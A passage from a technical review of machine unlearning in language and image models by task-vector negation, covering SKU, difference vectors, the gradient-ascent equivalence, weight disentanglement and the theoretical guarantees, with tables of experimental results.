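Lee and colleagues train the copy until it overfits, meaning that it starts to memorise the examples. Less training can make the subtraction less effective. When Liu and colleagues subtracted a vector from early in the run on Llama-2-7B, the share of harmful answers fell only from 57 to 54 percent. With a vector taken after 1,000 steps, it fell to 35 percent. Ilharco and colleagues found that training length made little difference after a few hundred steps, but they were adding vectors, and their steps were much larger. Liu and colleagues used two examples per step on this model, so 1,000 steps covered 2,000 examples. Ilharco and colleagues' image models would have seen that many within 16 steps.

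More training eventually stops helping. Once the copy has memorised the forget set, the remaining gradients are tiny and contain little about the target, as was the case for the original model in the Books experiment.

### What else the copy learns

Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in the text. In the sentence "The author was born in Kuwait City", only the last two words are worth forgetting, but fine-tuning also trains the copy on the other five, so the task vector includes sentence patterns, answer length and tone as well as the fact.

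Zhou and colleagues tried to separate general words from unwanted ones. One of their methods hides each word of an answer in turn and has DistilBERT, a small language model, predict it. Words that DistilBERT predicts correctly count as general, and the rest count as unwanted. Their second method uses ChatGPT to sort the words. They then restricted the NPO loss to the unwanted words of TOFU's 5 percent task. Model utility still fell by 74 percent, compared with a fall from 0.76 to 0.11 for ordinary NPO, and the loss on the general words rose even though the training didn't target them. They had to add a term that preserved those words.

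That experiment used an optimisation-based method, but task vectors could have the same problem. Fine-tuning the copy only on the factual words would probably not keep style out of the vector, because the weight changes that encode a fact also affect the words around it.

The starting weights also affect what the vector contains. A model already tuned on thousands of TOFU answers has learned their format, so further fine-tuning adds little about format. Separate fine-tuning starts from an earlier checkpoint, which must learn the format and the facts together. The resulting vector may therefore contain more information about the target, but also more of what the model needs to answer questions about the retained authors, which would help explain over-forgetting.

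### Shaping the fine-tuning: SKU

Liu and colleagues concluded from their harmful-answer experiments that fine-tuning on the unwanted data and subtracting the result is not enough. After plain negation, OPT-2.7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B still gave harmful answers to between 29.5 and 37 percent of the questions used in training. Their method, Selective Knowledge negation Unlearning (SKU), keeps the subtraction but changes what the copy learns beforehand.

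1. Train the copy on harmful questions with their own harmful answers. This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and plain negation uses nothing else.
2. At the same time, train it to answer each harmful question with harmful answers taken at random from other questions.
3. Also push its output probabilities on normal questions away from those of the original model.
4. Subtract the whole weight change from the original model, with $\lambda = 1$.

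They removed the second and third objectives in turn to see what each contributed. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B. Perplexity is for the replies to normal questions.

| Training before the subtraction | Harmful answers, questions used (%) | Harmful answers, new questions (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57 | 55 | 19.8 |
| Ordinary loss only | 35 | 39 | 72.2 |
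| Ordinary loss and divergence on normal questions | 28.5 | 32 | 22.9 |
| Ordinary loss and mismatched answers | 5.5 | 6 | 30.5 |
| All three (SKU) | 3 | 3.5 | 24.9 |

Most of the removal comes from the mismatched answers. Liu and colleagues attribute this to variety, since the copy is trained on many harmful answers to each question and the subtraction can then remove a wider range of them. A closely related explanation is that mismatching weakens the link between a question and its particular answer. The copy would then learn a general tendency to give harmful answers to such questions, which would be the better thing to subtract. Dou and colleagues use the same kind of mismatched training on their books, but describe it as noise that prevents overfitting.

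The divergence objective has a weaker rationale. Liu and colleagues argue that if the copy's replies to normal questions move away from the original model's, the subtraction will reverse the effect and preserve those replies. But the original model's divergence from itself is already zero, and a step in either direction increases it, so the subtraction should move the model's behaviour about as far from the original in the opposite direction. The signs in their printed update rule would also pull the outputs together, contrary to their description. The objective clearly improved perplexity on Llama-2-7B, but the reason is uncertain. It may have pushed the copy towards worse writing, so that the opposite step led towards more predictable text.

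The perplexity scores also need caution, because they come from a separate GPT-2 model that rates how natural the replies are, so a fluent wrong answer can score well. Liu and colleagues also used a score called BLEURT to measure how closely the replies to normal questions matched the original model's in meaning. It fell sharply, from 0.85 for the original to −1.21 after SKU. Fine-tuning on safe answers also lowered it to −0.85, so much of the drop may come from harmless changes in wording, but the score offers little evidence that the model still gives the answers it used to.

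GPT-4 judged whether replies were harmful, and its instructions counted blank replies and irrelevant but innocuous text as harmless. By this standard, gradient ascent cut the rate of harmful replies to 1 or 2 percent, but it pushed perplexity above 1,000. SKU's replies were far more fluent, so its low rate means more, but the test can't distinguish a model that has lost a dangerous procedure from one that changes the subject. Liu and colleagues used no scaling coefficient, so they didn't show how much a larger step could have reduced harmful replies under plain negation. On Llama-2-7B, plain negation had already damaged fluency so badly that there was little room for a larger step.

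### Subtracting the difference between two copies

If the trouble is that a task vector contains style and format as well as the target, a second fine-tuned copy might cancel them. An engineer would train copy A on the unwanted material and copy B on material that matches it in every other respect, both from the same starting weights, and then subtract the difference:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \lambda(\theta_A - \theta_B).$$

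Anything both runs learn in the same way cancels in the difference vector $\theta_A - \theta_B$. The two runs would need the same settings, because the vector would also include the effects of any difference in learning rate or training length.

In *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues control how a model writes by taking the difference between the weights of models trained on contrasting styles and adding it to a base model at an adjustable strength. This supports the idea that the difference between two copies can isolate a style, though adding a style is easier than removing knowledge while leaving everything else intact.

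The toxic-text experiment would have been a good place to try the subtraction, since Ilharco and colleagues already had copies of GPT-2 Large fine-tuned on toxic and on non-toxic comments. The difference between the two copies should contain less of what all online comments share, such as length and informality, and more of the toxicity.

Matching material for facts is easy to write, and TOFU already supplies false answers in the same template as the true ones, which copy B could train on. But subtracting $\theta_A - \theta_B$ adds copy B's training to the original model, so it moves the model towards the false answers as well as away from the true ones. The edited model might then confidently state a wrong birthplace, whereas a model retrained without the author would have no particular birthplace to give. Training copy B on many different false answers to each question might reduce that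 risk, since no single answer would gain much probability.

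## Why subtracting an update undoes learning

If the fine-tuned copy takes only one training step, negation is exactly one step of gradient ascent. Over longer runs, the two methods give different results. This difference explains why negation is usually gentler than gradient ascent and why it barely affects text the model has already memorised.

### One gradient step

Suppose the copy takes one step of gradient descent from the original weights $\theta$, using the whole forget set to compute the gradient. With step size $\eta$, the fine-tuned weights and the task vector are

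$$\theta_{\text{ft}} = \theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta), \qquad \tau = -\eta\nabla L(\theta).$$

Subtracting the vector then gives

$$\theta - \lambda\tau = \theta + \lambda\eta\nabla L(\theta),$$

which is one step of gradient ascent with step size $\lambda\eta$. For a small step, the loss on the forget set changes by the gradient times the movement:

$$L(\theta - \lambda\tau) \approx L(\theta) + \lambda\eta\,\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert^2.$$

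The last term is a squared length, so it is positive unless the gradient is zero. The fine-tuning step lowered the loss by about $\eta\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert^2$, so subtracting the update with $\lambda = 1$ raises the loss by about the same amount. This fits the loose pattern Ilharco and colleagues found in their image tasks, where tasks that gained more accuracy from fine-tuning tended to lose more from subtraction.

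### An example with one weight

A simple example is a model with a single weight $w$ that answers one yes-or-no question. It gives the right answer a probability of $1/(1+e^{-w})$, so its loss is $\log(1+e^{-w})$. At $w = 0$ the model is guessing, and its loss is 0.69. The slope of the loss is $-1/(1+e^{w})$, whose size is the probability of the wrong answer. With a step size of 1, each training step increases $w$ by that probability. The table shows how $w$ changes, starting from 0.

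| Steps | Fine-tuned copy | Negation, $\lambda = 1$ | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.88 | −1.12 |
| 3 | 1.17 | −1.17 | −1.88 |
| 10 | 2.26 | −2.26 | −8.64 |

After one step, the two methods agree, as the derivation requires. The formula predicts that the loss falls by 0.25 in one direction and rises by 0.25 in the other. The loss actually falls by 0.22 and rises by 0.28, because the curve gets steeper as the loss increases.

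From the second step on, ascent computes the slope on a model that has already got worse, so its steps grow towards 1, while fine-tuning computes it on a model that has improved, so its steps shrink. The third step is 0.75 for ascent and 0.29 for fine-tuning, and the tenth is almost exactly 1 for ascent and 0.10 for fine-tuning. After ten steps, the negated model still gives the right answer a probability of about 9 percent, compared with 0.02 percent after ascent.

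Neither method stops once the model is back to guessing. The model started out guessing, and after three steps of fine-tuning followed by subtraction, it had a 24 percent chance of giving the right answer, which is worse than a coin toss. The same thing may have happened to the digit-reading model of Ilharco and colleagues, whose accuracy on MNIST fell well below chance. Subtraction raises the loss on the correct labels, and that loss can rise above that of a model that knows nothing.

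### The error term over many steps

The gap between the two columns has a general form. Let $g$ be the gradient at the original weights and $H$ the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. After $k$ full-batch steps with $\lambda = 1$,

$$\theta_{\text{neg}} - \theta_{\text{ascent}} \approx -k(k-1)\,\eta^2 Hg.$$

The gap is zero at $k = 1$ and grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. In the example, $H = 0.25$ and $g = -0.5$, so the formula predicts a gap of 0.75 after three steps. The true gap is 0.71.

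Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, prove a more general result for adding task vectors. They fine-tune a model separately on several tasks, add up the task vectors with a coefficient $\alpha$, and compare the result with a model trained on all the tasks jointly at step size $\alpha\eta$. After one epoch (one pass over the data) the two models are identical. After $k > 1$ epochs they differ by

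$$\theta_{\text{TA}}^{(k)} - \theta_{\text{MT}}^{(k)} = \eta^2 C + O(\eta^3).$$

$C$ is a sum over tasks and epochs. Each term multiplies a task's Hessian by the accumulated difference between the joint gradient and that task's own gradient. The algebra also holds for negative $\alpha$. With one task and $\alpha = -1$, addition becomes negation, joint training becomes gradient ascent, and $C$ reduces to the $-k(k-1)Hg$ above. The theorem in the main text omits a factor of $-\alpha$ that appears in the appendix, but the factor is 1 in this case.

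They also bound the size of $C$ for feed-forward networks, in which each layer passes its output to the next. The bound has little practical use because, for a common type of network, it grows with the cube of a product that has one factor per layer. If each of twelve layers could double the length of its input, that cube alone would be about 69 billion.

The exact match after one epoch also depends on defining an epoch as a single step on the average gradient of the whole dataset. Real fine-tuning splits the data into batches and takes many steps per epoch, so even one epoch produces a vector with some curvature error.

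### How much the first epoch decides

The one-step account remains a fair guide to longer runs if most of the fine-tuning run follows the first gradient. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues tested this on seven image-classification datasets. The first epoch contributed the largest share of the total gradient length. The gradients of the first five epochs also had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the first epoch's gradient, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Adding together models fine-tuned for one epoch worked about as well as adding together fully trained ones.

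*Model Merging* (2026) presents the same theory with a different measurement, the similarity between the task vector after one epoch and after $k$ epochs. It exceeds 0.8 at the second epoch for every task and stays above 0.6 through the tenth. Part of this similarity is automatic, because the later vector includes the first epoch's movement. Two equally long steps in unrelated directions would give a similarity of 0.71 between the first step and the total, and ten would give 0.32. The automatic similarity is higher if the first step is the longest, as it was here. The value at ten epochs probably reflects a shared direction, but the value at two epochs is weak evidence of one.

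All of this evidence comes from image classifiers, and the tests of combined models cover addition, not subtraction. A language model learning facts may behave differently. It could learn the format of the answers in the first epoch and the facts themselves later, so the first-epoch vector would mostly reflect format. *Model Merging* also lists extending its analysis to Adam and small batches as an open problem, and language models normally train with both.

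For one step, multiplying the vector by $\lambda$ is equivalent to multiplying the fine-tuning learning rate by $\lambda$, but *Task Vector Descent* (2026) shows that the error term makes the two differ over several steps. Multiplying the vector scales everything in it by $\lambda$, including the corrections that arise because each step changes the gradient for the next, whereas multiplying the learning rate scales those corrections by $\lambda^2$ to leading order. Halving the learning rate and doubling $\lambda$ therefore changes the edit.

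### When the model already knows the answer

An unlearning request concerns something the model has learned, so suppose that the original one-weight model is no longer guessing. It reached $w = 1.17$ by taking three fine-tuning steps from an earlier checkpoint at $w = 0$, and it gives the right answer a probability of 76 percent. A model retrained without the question would stay at $w = 0$.

Separate fine-tuning trains the earlier checkpoint for the same three steps and subtracts the resulting change of 1.17, which restores the weight to exactly 0. Three steps of gradient ascent from 1.17 lower the weight only to 0.31. Continued fine-tuning trains a copy of the model for three more steps, which changes the copy's weight by 0.60. Subtracting that change from the original model leaves its weight at 0.57, so it is still 64 percent likely to give the right answer. Only separate fine-tuning completely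 undoes the learning, and it does so here because there is no other training data whose effect could overlap with the target's.

The contrast is sharper for a model that has memorised the answer. At $w = 5$ the right answer has a probability of 99.3 percent, so the first step of either ascent or fine-tuning changes $w$ by only 0.007. Ascent speeds up as the model gets worse, and it lowers the probability to 50 percent after about 155 steps. Over the same number of steps, continued fine-tuning moves the copy from 5 to 5.71. Subtracting that change from the original model gives $w = 4.29$, where the right answer still has a probability of 98.6 percent.

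This could account for part of the poor result on memorised books in MUSE. It also supports the advice of Ilharco and colleagues to use a gradient-ascent vector for behaviour that the model already shows strongly, since gradient ascent can leave the flat region, unlike fine-tuning. With one weight, a $\lambda$ of about 7 would solve the problem because there is only one direction, but a real network has billions of directions, and a large $\lambda$ also magnifies any other changes made in the last small steps.

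### The logistic-regression result

In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) base a formal argument for negation on the growing steps of gradient ascent and the shrinking steps of fine-tuning. Their method uses task vectors to handle repeated unlearning requests. They justify this choice with two theorems about logistic regression, a simple classifier that has one weight per input feature and generalises the example above. They conclude that the task-vector method converges and gradient ascent doesn't, so the task-vector method should be less likely to make the model forget too much.

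The first theorem assumes full-batch gradient descent with a fixed step size below $2/L$, where $L$ here is a constant that limits how quickly the gradient can change. The fine-tuning loss then falls at every step and approaches its minimum. This is standard for gradient descent on a convex loss, which has no local minima apart from the lowest one.

The second theorem states that under gradient ascent the length of the gradient never drops below a fixed positive number, so the loss rises without limit. The proof also requires the inputs to be nearly orthogonal, a condition missing from the theorem's statement. Specifically, the overlap between any two of $n$ examples must be at most a constant divided by $n$, and small enough that the other examples together change the effect on each one by no more than half.

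The argument adapts a proof in *Negative Preference Optimization*, which states its conditions in full, including bounded inputs and starting weights, and no more examples than features. Under these conditions, gradient ascent moves the weights a distance that grows in proportion to the number of steps, while training with the NPO loss moves them a distance that grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

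However, the two theorems of Wuerkaixi and colleagues are about different models. The ascent theorem concerns the model an engineer would use. The task-vector theorem concerns the loss of the fine-tuned copy, which the engineer throws away after the subtraction, and it gives no bound on the loss of the negated model.

In the one-weight example, the copy's loss converges to zero, but its weight keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, and the negated weight moves just as far the other way. The same happens in any logistic regression that meets the condition in the ascent proof, because nearly orthogonal examples can always be classified perfectly. Scaling up weights that classify every example correctly always lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimize it, and both the copy's weights and the negated model's weights diverge. If some examples contradict each other,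 both models can settle at finite weights, but the ascent proof no longer applies.

Ascent takes 12 steps to push the single weight past −10, while the fine-tuned copy needs about 22,000 steps to reach 10. An engineer who trains for too long will therefore do far less harm with negation than with ascent. The theorems support this weaker conclusion, which is probably the one that matters in practice.

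### Whether the assumptions hold for language models

The assumptions mostly fail for language models. A language model's loss isn't convex in its weights, so a suitable step size no longer guarantees reaching the lowest possible loss. Sun and Raskutti partly defend the assumptions by proving that a very wide transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) behaves almost like a linear model during fine-tuning. But their result concerns regression, and in their setting even pre-training moves the weights only slightly from their random starting values, which is hard to believe of a model that has learned a language.

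The near-orthogonality condition is less likely to hold. Deletion requests tend to cover similar material, as Wuerkaixi and colleagues point out, and the answers in TOFU share sentence patterns and subject matter. The allowed overlap also shrinks as the forget set grows. If only the last layer were trained, the condition would be impossible to meet for MUSE's news articles, because that layer uses a few thousand dimensions per token, too few for 0.8 million tokens to all be nearly orthogonal. Training every layer removes that limit, but the texts are still similar.

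Language models also differ from the theorems in their optimiser. They usually train with AdamW, a variant of Adam whose steps, as *Negative Preference Optimization* notes, don't depend on the overall scale of the loss. An optimiser that used only the sign of the gradient would take equally long steps in both directions, so negation and ascent would land on the same weight in the one-weight example. Adam comes close to this when successive gradients agree. Step length therefore explains less of the difference between negation and ascent in language models than the theorems suggest. More of it must come from direction, since ascent keeps computing gradients on a model that it has already damaged.

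One part of the argument does apply to language models. Once a model gives the correct token almost no probability, the ascent gradient for that token's score stays close to its maximum size, so ascent keeps changing the weights long after the fact is gone. *Negative Preference Optimization* reports that on Llama-2-7B, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality on TOFU's 1 percent task at the sixth step and then deteriorated drastically. Ascent can thus diverge in a language model even though the proof doesn't cover that case. The proof's conditions are sufficient for divergence, but other conditions may be too.

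Wuerkaixi and colleagues also compared negation directly with a version of gradient ascent that penalised changes on the retain set. They used each method to make Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft language model, forget four TOFU authors. Both cut word overlap with the correct answers from 0.96 to 0.40. Model utility fell from 0.52 to 0.48 with negation and to 0.40 with ascent. This agrees with the theory, but NPO with a retention term did as well as negation, with utility of 0.48 and overlap of 0.38. NPO's loss pushes the model less as it forgets, and this seems to protect utility about as well as negation, which trains a copy whose steps shrink.

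### What happens to everything else

The gradient account predicts that the target gets worse. It makes no general prediction about the model's other abilities. For one step, the loss on some other dataset $R$ changes by

$$L_R(\theta - \lambda\tau) - L_R(\theta) \approx \lambda\eta\,\nabla L_R(\theta)\cdot\nabla L(\theta).$$

When the two gradients point in similar directions, the product on the right is large and positive, so the edit also damages $R$. The product is zero when the gradients are at right angles. Two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, but the gradients of one network on two kinds of text aren't random.

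A single gradient ascent step of the same size has exactly the same effect on $R$, so the first-order account gives no reason to expect negation to preserve more of the model's other abilities than ascent does. In the CLIP experiments of Ilharco and colleagues, negation reduced accuracy sharply on the target tasks but only slightly on ImageNet. Reversing a gradient should produce the large drop on the targets, but the small drop on ImageNet depends on how the network's skills were organized before fine-tuning.

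## Weight disentanglement: why other abilities can survive the subtraction

Subtracting a task vector for handwritten digits changes weights that the network also uses to recognise dogs. The network can still recognise dogs afterwards if those changes barely affect its output on photographs of dogs. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) calls this property weight disentanglement and argues that it is the only property task arithmetic requires. The paper tests it on CLIP with the eight image tasks used by Ilharco and colleagues.

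### The definition and the error measure

Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the network's output for an input $x$. Each task $t$ has a task vector $\tau_t$ and a set of inputs $D_t$, and no input belongs to two tasks. The network has the *task arithmetic property* if, over some range of coefficients $\alpha_t$,

$$f\Big(x;\theta+\sum_t \alpha_t\tau_t\Big)=\begin{cases} f(x;\theta+\alpha_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x\in D_t\\ f(x;\theta) & \text{if } x \text{ is in none of the sets.}\end{cases}$$

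The output for a digit then depends on the digit vector alone, whatever other vectors an engineer has added or subtracted. An input outside all the tasks gets the same output as before. Unlearning one task uses a single vector with the coefficient $-\lambda$, and the property reduces to

$$f(x;\theta-\lambda\tau)=f(x;\theta)\quad\text{for } x\notin D.$$

This condition does not restrict how the model behaves on inputs inside $D$, so even a vector that changed nothing would satisfy it. Disentanglement can explain why other abilities survive, but explaining why the target ability is lost requires the gradient argument.

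Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues define weight disentanglement in an equivalent way, as the possibility of writing the network as a sum of separate pieces:

$$f\Big(x;\theta+\sum_t \alpha_t\tau_t\Big)=\sum_t g_t(x;\alpha_t\tau_t)+g_0(x).$$

Each $g_t$ is zero outside $D_t$ and depends only on its own task's vector, while $g_0$ covers the remaining inputs. These functions can be arbitrarily nonlinear in the weights.

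Real networks satisfy this only approximately. The *disentanglement error* measures how far a pair of tasks falls short:

$$\xi(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)=\sum_{t=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_t}\big[\operatorname{dist}\big(f(x;\theta+\alpha_t\tau_t),\,f(x;\theta+\alpha_1\tau_1+\alpha_2\tau_2)\big)\big].$$

For classifiers, the distance is 1 if the two predicted classes differ and 0 if they agree, so the error lies between 0 and 2. With $\alpha_1=0$ and $\alpha_2=-\lambda$, the error is the share of task 1's inputs whose predicted label changes after task 2's vector is subtracted. If subtracting the digit vector changes the labels of 50 out of 1,000 car photographs, the error is 0.05. This measure is stricter than lost accuracy because it also counts changes from one wrong label to another.

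On ViT-B/32, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that the error was small near the original weights and much larger when both coefficients exceeded 1. The error is also specific to each pair of tasks, so a vector that barely affects ImageNet may still interfere with another task, as Park and Cho's edits did with CIFAR-100.

### Whether linearity explains it

Before this work, the usual explanation was that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network behaves like a linear function of them. The linear version of a network is its first-order, or tangent, approximation:

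$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta+\tau)=f(x;\theta)+\tau^{\top}\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta).$$

The last term multiplies each weight's change by the rate at which the output responds to that weight, then adds up the results. For example, a toy network that multiplies its input by the same weight twice computes $f=w^2x$. If the weight starts at $w=1$, raising it to 1.1 gives an output of $1.21x$, and the approximation gives $1.20x$. Raising it to 2 gives $4x$, but the approximation gives only $3x$.

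In a linear model, subtracting a vector changes every output by exactly the opposite of what adding it would do, and the effects of several vectors add up. That would make arithmetic on weights predictable, but the outputs for dogs would still change by $-\lambda\tau^{\top}\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)$, which could be large.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested whether CLIP's fine-tuning stays in the linear range. They applied task vectors from ordinary fine-tuning to the linear model $f_{\text{lin}}$. If fine-tuning had stayed in that range, the linear model would have matched the fine-tuned network, but its accuracy on the tasks was significantly lower for every model size. When they added all eight vectors together, the nonlinear ViT-B/32 averaged 71.4 percent across the tasks, and its linear version averaged 57.1 percent.

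Subtraction had the opposite result. The table gives percentages averaged over the eight targets, under the usual rule that the edit must keep 95 percent of ImageNet accuracy.

| Edit | ViT-B/32, target | ViT-B/32, ImageNet | ViT-L/14, target | ViT-L/14, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 48.4 | 63.4 | 64.4 | 75.5 |
| Ordinary vector, real network | 24.0 | 60.7 | 18.0 | 72.5 |
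| Ordinary vector, linear model | 14.8 | 60.3 | 12.1 | 71.8 |
| Linearised fine-tuning | 10.9 | 60.8 | 7.9 | 72.5 |

The last row comes from fine-tuning $f_{\text{lin}}$ itself, which optimizes the vector for the linear model. On ViT-B/32, negating this vector left target accuracy 13.1 points lower than ordinary negation did, with about the same drop in ImageNet accuracy.

So linearity can't explain task arithmetic in general, because the real networks leave the linear range and their performance depends partly on what they learn outside it. But the evidence for that comes from fine-tuned accuracy and from addition. In subtraction, the nonlinear part of the network's response seems to have mostly made results worse. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that disentanglement error stayed low over a wider range of coefficients in the linear models, so an engineer can reduce accuracy on the target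 task further before ImageNet accuracy drops.

Linearised fine-tuning is slower and needs more storage than ordinary fine-tuning. Jin, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only*, measured both effects on a network of 222 million weights. Training took 41 minutes instead of 18, and the model had to store 470 million numbers, because $f_{\text{lin}}$ needs both the original weights and the task vector.

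That storage is a serious problem for unlearning. The edited model computes $f(x;\theta)-\lambda\tau^{\top}\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)$ with the original weights $\theta$ unchanged, so anyone who has the file can drop the second term and run the original model. In Ren and colleagues' terms, this is suppression, however low the target accuracy falls.

### Where the separation comes from

The linear model does make it easier to see why a digit vector might leave dogs alone. After linearised fine-tuning on examples $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the output for any input $x$ (for a network with a single output) is

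$$f_{\text{lin}}(x)=f(x;\theta)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta_i\,k(x_i,x),\qquad k(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta).$$

Training sets the numbers $\beta_i$. The function $k$, known as the neural tangent kernel, is large when changing the same weights moves the outputs for both inputs in the same direction. If $k$ is near zero for every pairing of a digit with a dog, fine-tuning on digits can't change the output for dogs much, and neither can subtracting the result. A small kernel isn't necessary, though, because large contributions could also cancel out.

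Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for this pattern in a ViT-B/32 trained on satellite photographs, using pictures of cars for comparison. They split the kernel into its basic components (its eigenfunctions) and kept those that the model used for the satellite task. These were much stronger on the satellite photographs than on the pictures of cars.

The separation appears to come from pre-training. A ViT-B/32 with random weights scored 5.3 percent on the eight tasks, about what guessing would give. Fine-tuning a copy on each task raised the average to 48.5 percent, but adding all eight vectors to the random weights gave a model that averaged only 5.5 percent. The linearised version also failed, with the fine-tuned copies averaging 27.8 percent and the combined model 3.8. Distance causes no curvature in a linear model, so this result largely rules out the explanation that the vectors failed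 to combine because training from random weights moved the network too far. In the linearised model, the vectors must have been changing outputs on each other's inputs. The experiment tested only addition, but the same interference would make subtracting one task's vector affect other tasks too.

It is not yet clear how pre-training produces the separation. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues leave the question open, and Favero's *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) still presents the link between weight directions and tasks as an empirical finding.

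*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* proposes that a well-trained network gives different tasks different internal features. Each column of a weight matrix corresponds to one feature. If digits and dogs use entirely different columns, fine-tuning the network on digits changes only columns that don't affect its output on dogs, so the two tasks are disentangled in the linear approximation. This is an ideal case, since tasks usually share features in practice, as the paper acknowledges.

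Its evidence from a real network is weak. The theory predicts that columns serving different tasks will be at right angles, and in a pre-trained ViT-B/16 the angles between columns cluster tightly around 90 degrees. But random columns with 768 entries, the width of that model, are also typically within about 2 degrees of a right angle, so the pattern doesn't show that pre-training separated anything.

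### What separate inputs mean for facts

The definition assumes that no input belongs to two tasks. This is plausible for images, since no photograph is both a satellite view and a handwritten digit, but much less plausible for facts in ordinary language.

Questions about the birthplaces of two TOFU authors are different strings, so the definition formally applies to them. Under it, an edit must change the answer to one question without changing the answer to the other, even though the questions may differ only in a name. The gradients for such similar questions probably point in similar directions, which makes $k$ large. In a linear model, a change that training makes to one answer will then carry over to the other, unless contributions from the remaining examples cancel it.

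Other inputs belong to both the forget set and the retain set. A language model makes a prediction after every token, so its inputs include short openings such as "She closed the door and", which could come from the novel to be forgotten or from many others. A request for a list of British novelists may also relate to both sets. For inputs like these, the definition doesn't determine what the edited model should output.

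Choosing which inputs belong in $D$ is also difficult. If $D$ contains only the questions in the forget set, a perfectly disentangled edit would leave the model able to answer rephrased versions of them. Removing the fact requires a $D$ that includes every paraphrase and translation, as well as questions that depend on the fact indirectly, and nobody can list all of those. An edit meant to remove a fact can therefore be too narrow as easily as too broad. This is less of a problem for digits, because the fine-tuning data represent the whole task well enough.

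### A guarantee for a one-layer transformer

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, do not assume linearity and allow the tasks to be related. They prove when negation works for a transformer with one layer and one attention head, the component that controls how much information each token takes from the others.

Their tasks resemble judging a review by counting its positive and negative words. Every token is a vector of length 1. A task has a pattern $\mu$, and each token is either $\mu$, its opposite $-\mu$, or one of a set of neutral vectors at right angles to $\mu$. The correct label is $+1$ if $\mu$ occurs more often than $-\mu$, and $-1$ if it occurs less often. Two tasks with patterns $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are irrelevant to each other if $\alpha=\mu_1\cdot\mu_2$ is zero, aligned if it is positive, and contradictory if it is negative.

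In this model, fine-tuning on enough data concentrates attention on the tokens that carry the task's pattern and turns a constant fraction of the rows in the next weight matrix towards $\mu$ or $-\mu$. The resulting task vector therefore affects an input only to the extent that the input's tokens overlap with $\mu$.

Li and colleagues study the model $\theta_0+\tau_1-\lambda\tau_2$, which should do well on task 1 and badly on task 2. (They write the coefficient with the opposite sign.) Their guarantee depends on $\alpha$:

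- For irrelevant tasks ($\alpha=0$), any $\lambda\ge 0$ works. The error on task 1 can grow by up to $\lambda\beta$, where $\beta$ is a small constant, so $\lambda$ should still be moderate.
- For contradictory tasks ($\alpha<0$), $\lambda$ must lie between a small positive threshold and an upper limit of order $1/\alpha^2$.
- For aligned tasks ($0<\alpha<1-c$, for a constant $c$), $\lambda$ must lie between $-c/2$ and 0. This allows adding a little of the second vector, and never subtracting any.

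Subtracting $\tau_2$ weakens the response along $\mu_2$. If $\mu_1$ points partly the same way, the subtraction also weakens the response that task 1 relies on. If $\mu_1$ points partly the opposite way, task 1 benefits.

This theorem shows less about forgetting than it seems to. For irrelevant tasks it permits $\lambda=0$, because a model that has only learned task 1 is already bad at task 2. It therefore shows only that subtracting an irrelevant vector does little harm. We can apply it to unlearning by idealising separate fine-tuning as additive and treating $\theta_0+\tau_1+\tau_2$ as the original model. The guarantee then covers subtracting $\tau_2$ once, even when the tasks are moderately aligned, but for aligned tasks it no longer applies if the engineer subtracts more of $\tau_2$ than the model contained.

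Li and colleagues tested the three cases on a pre-trained image model that had to tell odd digits from even ones. In task 1, they coloured 95 percent of the odd digits red and 95 percent of the even digits green. In task 2, they made colour unrelated to whether a digit was odd or even, related in a similar way to task 1, or related in the opposite way. They chose the coefficient that gave the largest gap between accuracy on the two tasks.

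| Relation of task 2 to task 1 | Best $\lambda$ | Task 1 accuracy (%) | Task 2 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0.6 | 95.0 | 50.3 |
| Aligned | 0 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| Contradictory | 1.0 | 94.2 | 5.0 |

The results match the theorem, but they don't show that subtraction removed anything, because a much simpler explanation fits them just as well. A model that classified digits by color alone, labeling red ones odd, would score 95 percent on task 1, and 50, 90 and 5 percent on the three versions of task 2. The first task vector alone could have given the model this rule.

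Li and colleagues tested removal on books. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, on the first two Harry Potter novels and *Pride and Prejudice* together. They made a task vector by fine-tuning separately on the first Harry Potter novel, then subtracted it with $\lambda=1$. The overlap between the model's continuations and the original text fell by 37 percent for the target novel, 35 percent for its sequel and 15 percent for *Pride and Prejudice*.

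Overlap scores therefore fell almost as much for the sequel as for the target. Li and colleagues also estimated how related the books were by comparing the outputs of models fine-tuned on each one. Similarity to the target was 0.50 for the sequel and 0.24 for *Pride and Prejudice*, so damage rose with similarity, as the theory predicts, but two comparison books are too few to establish a trend. The overlap scores were also only about 0.2 out of 1 before the subtraction, so the model could hardly recite any of the books, and part of each drop may reflect generally worse writing.

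### Training a better-separated vector

An engineer can't redo the pre-training, but can change the fine-tuning so that it produces a vector with fewer side effects. Linearised fine-tuning was the earliest method of this kind, and later ones try to avoid its extra computation or improve on its results. Filtering the finished vector is a separate approach.

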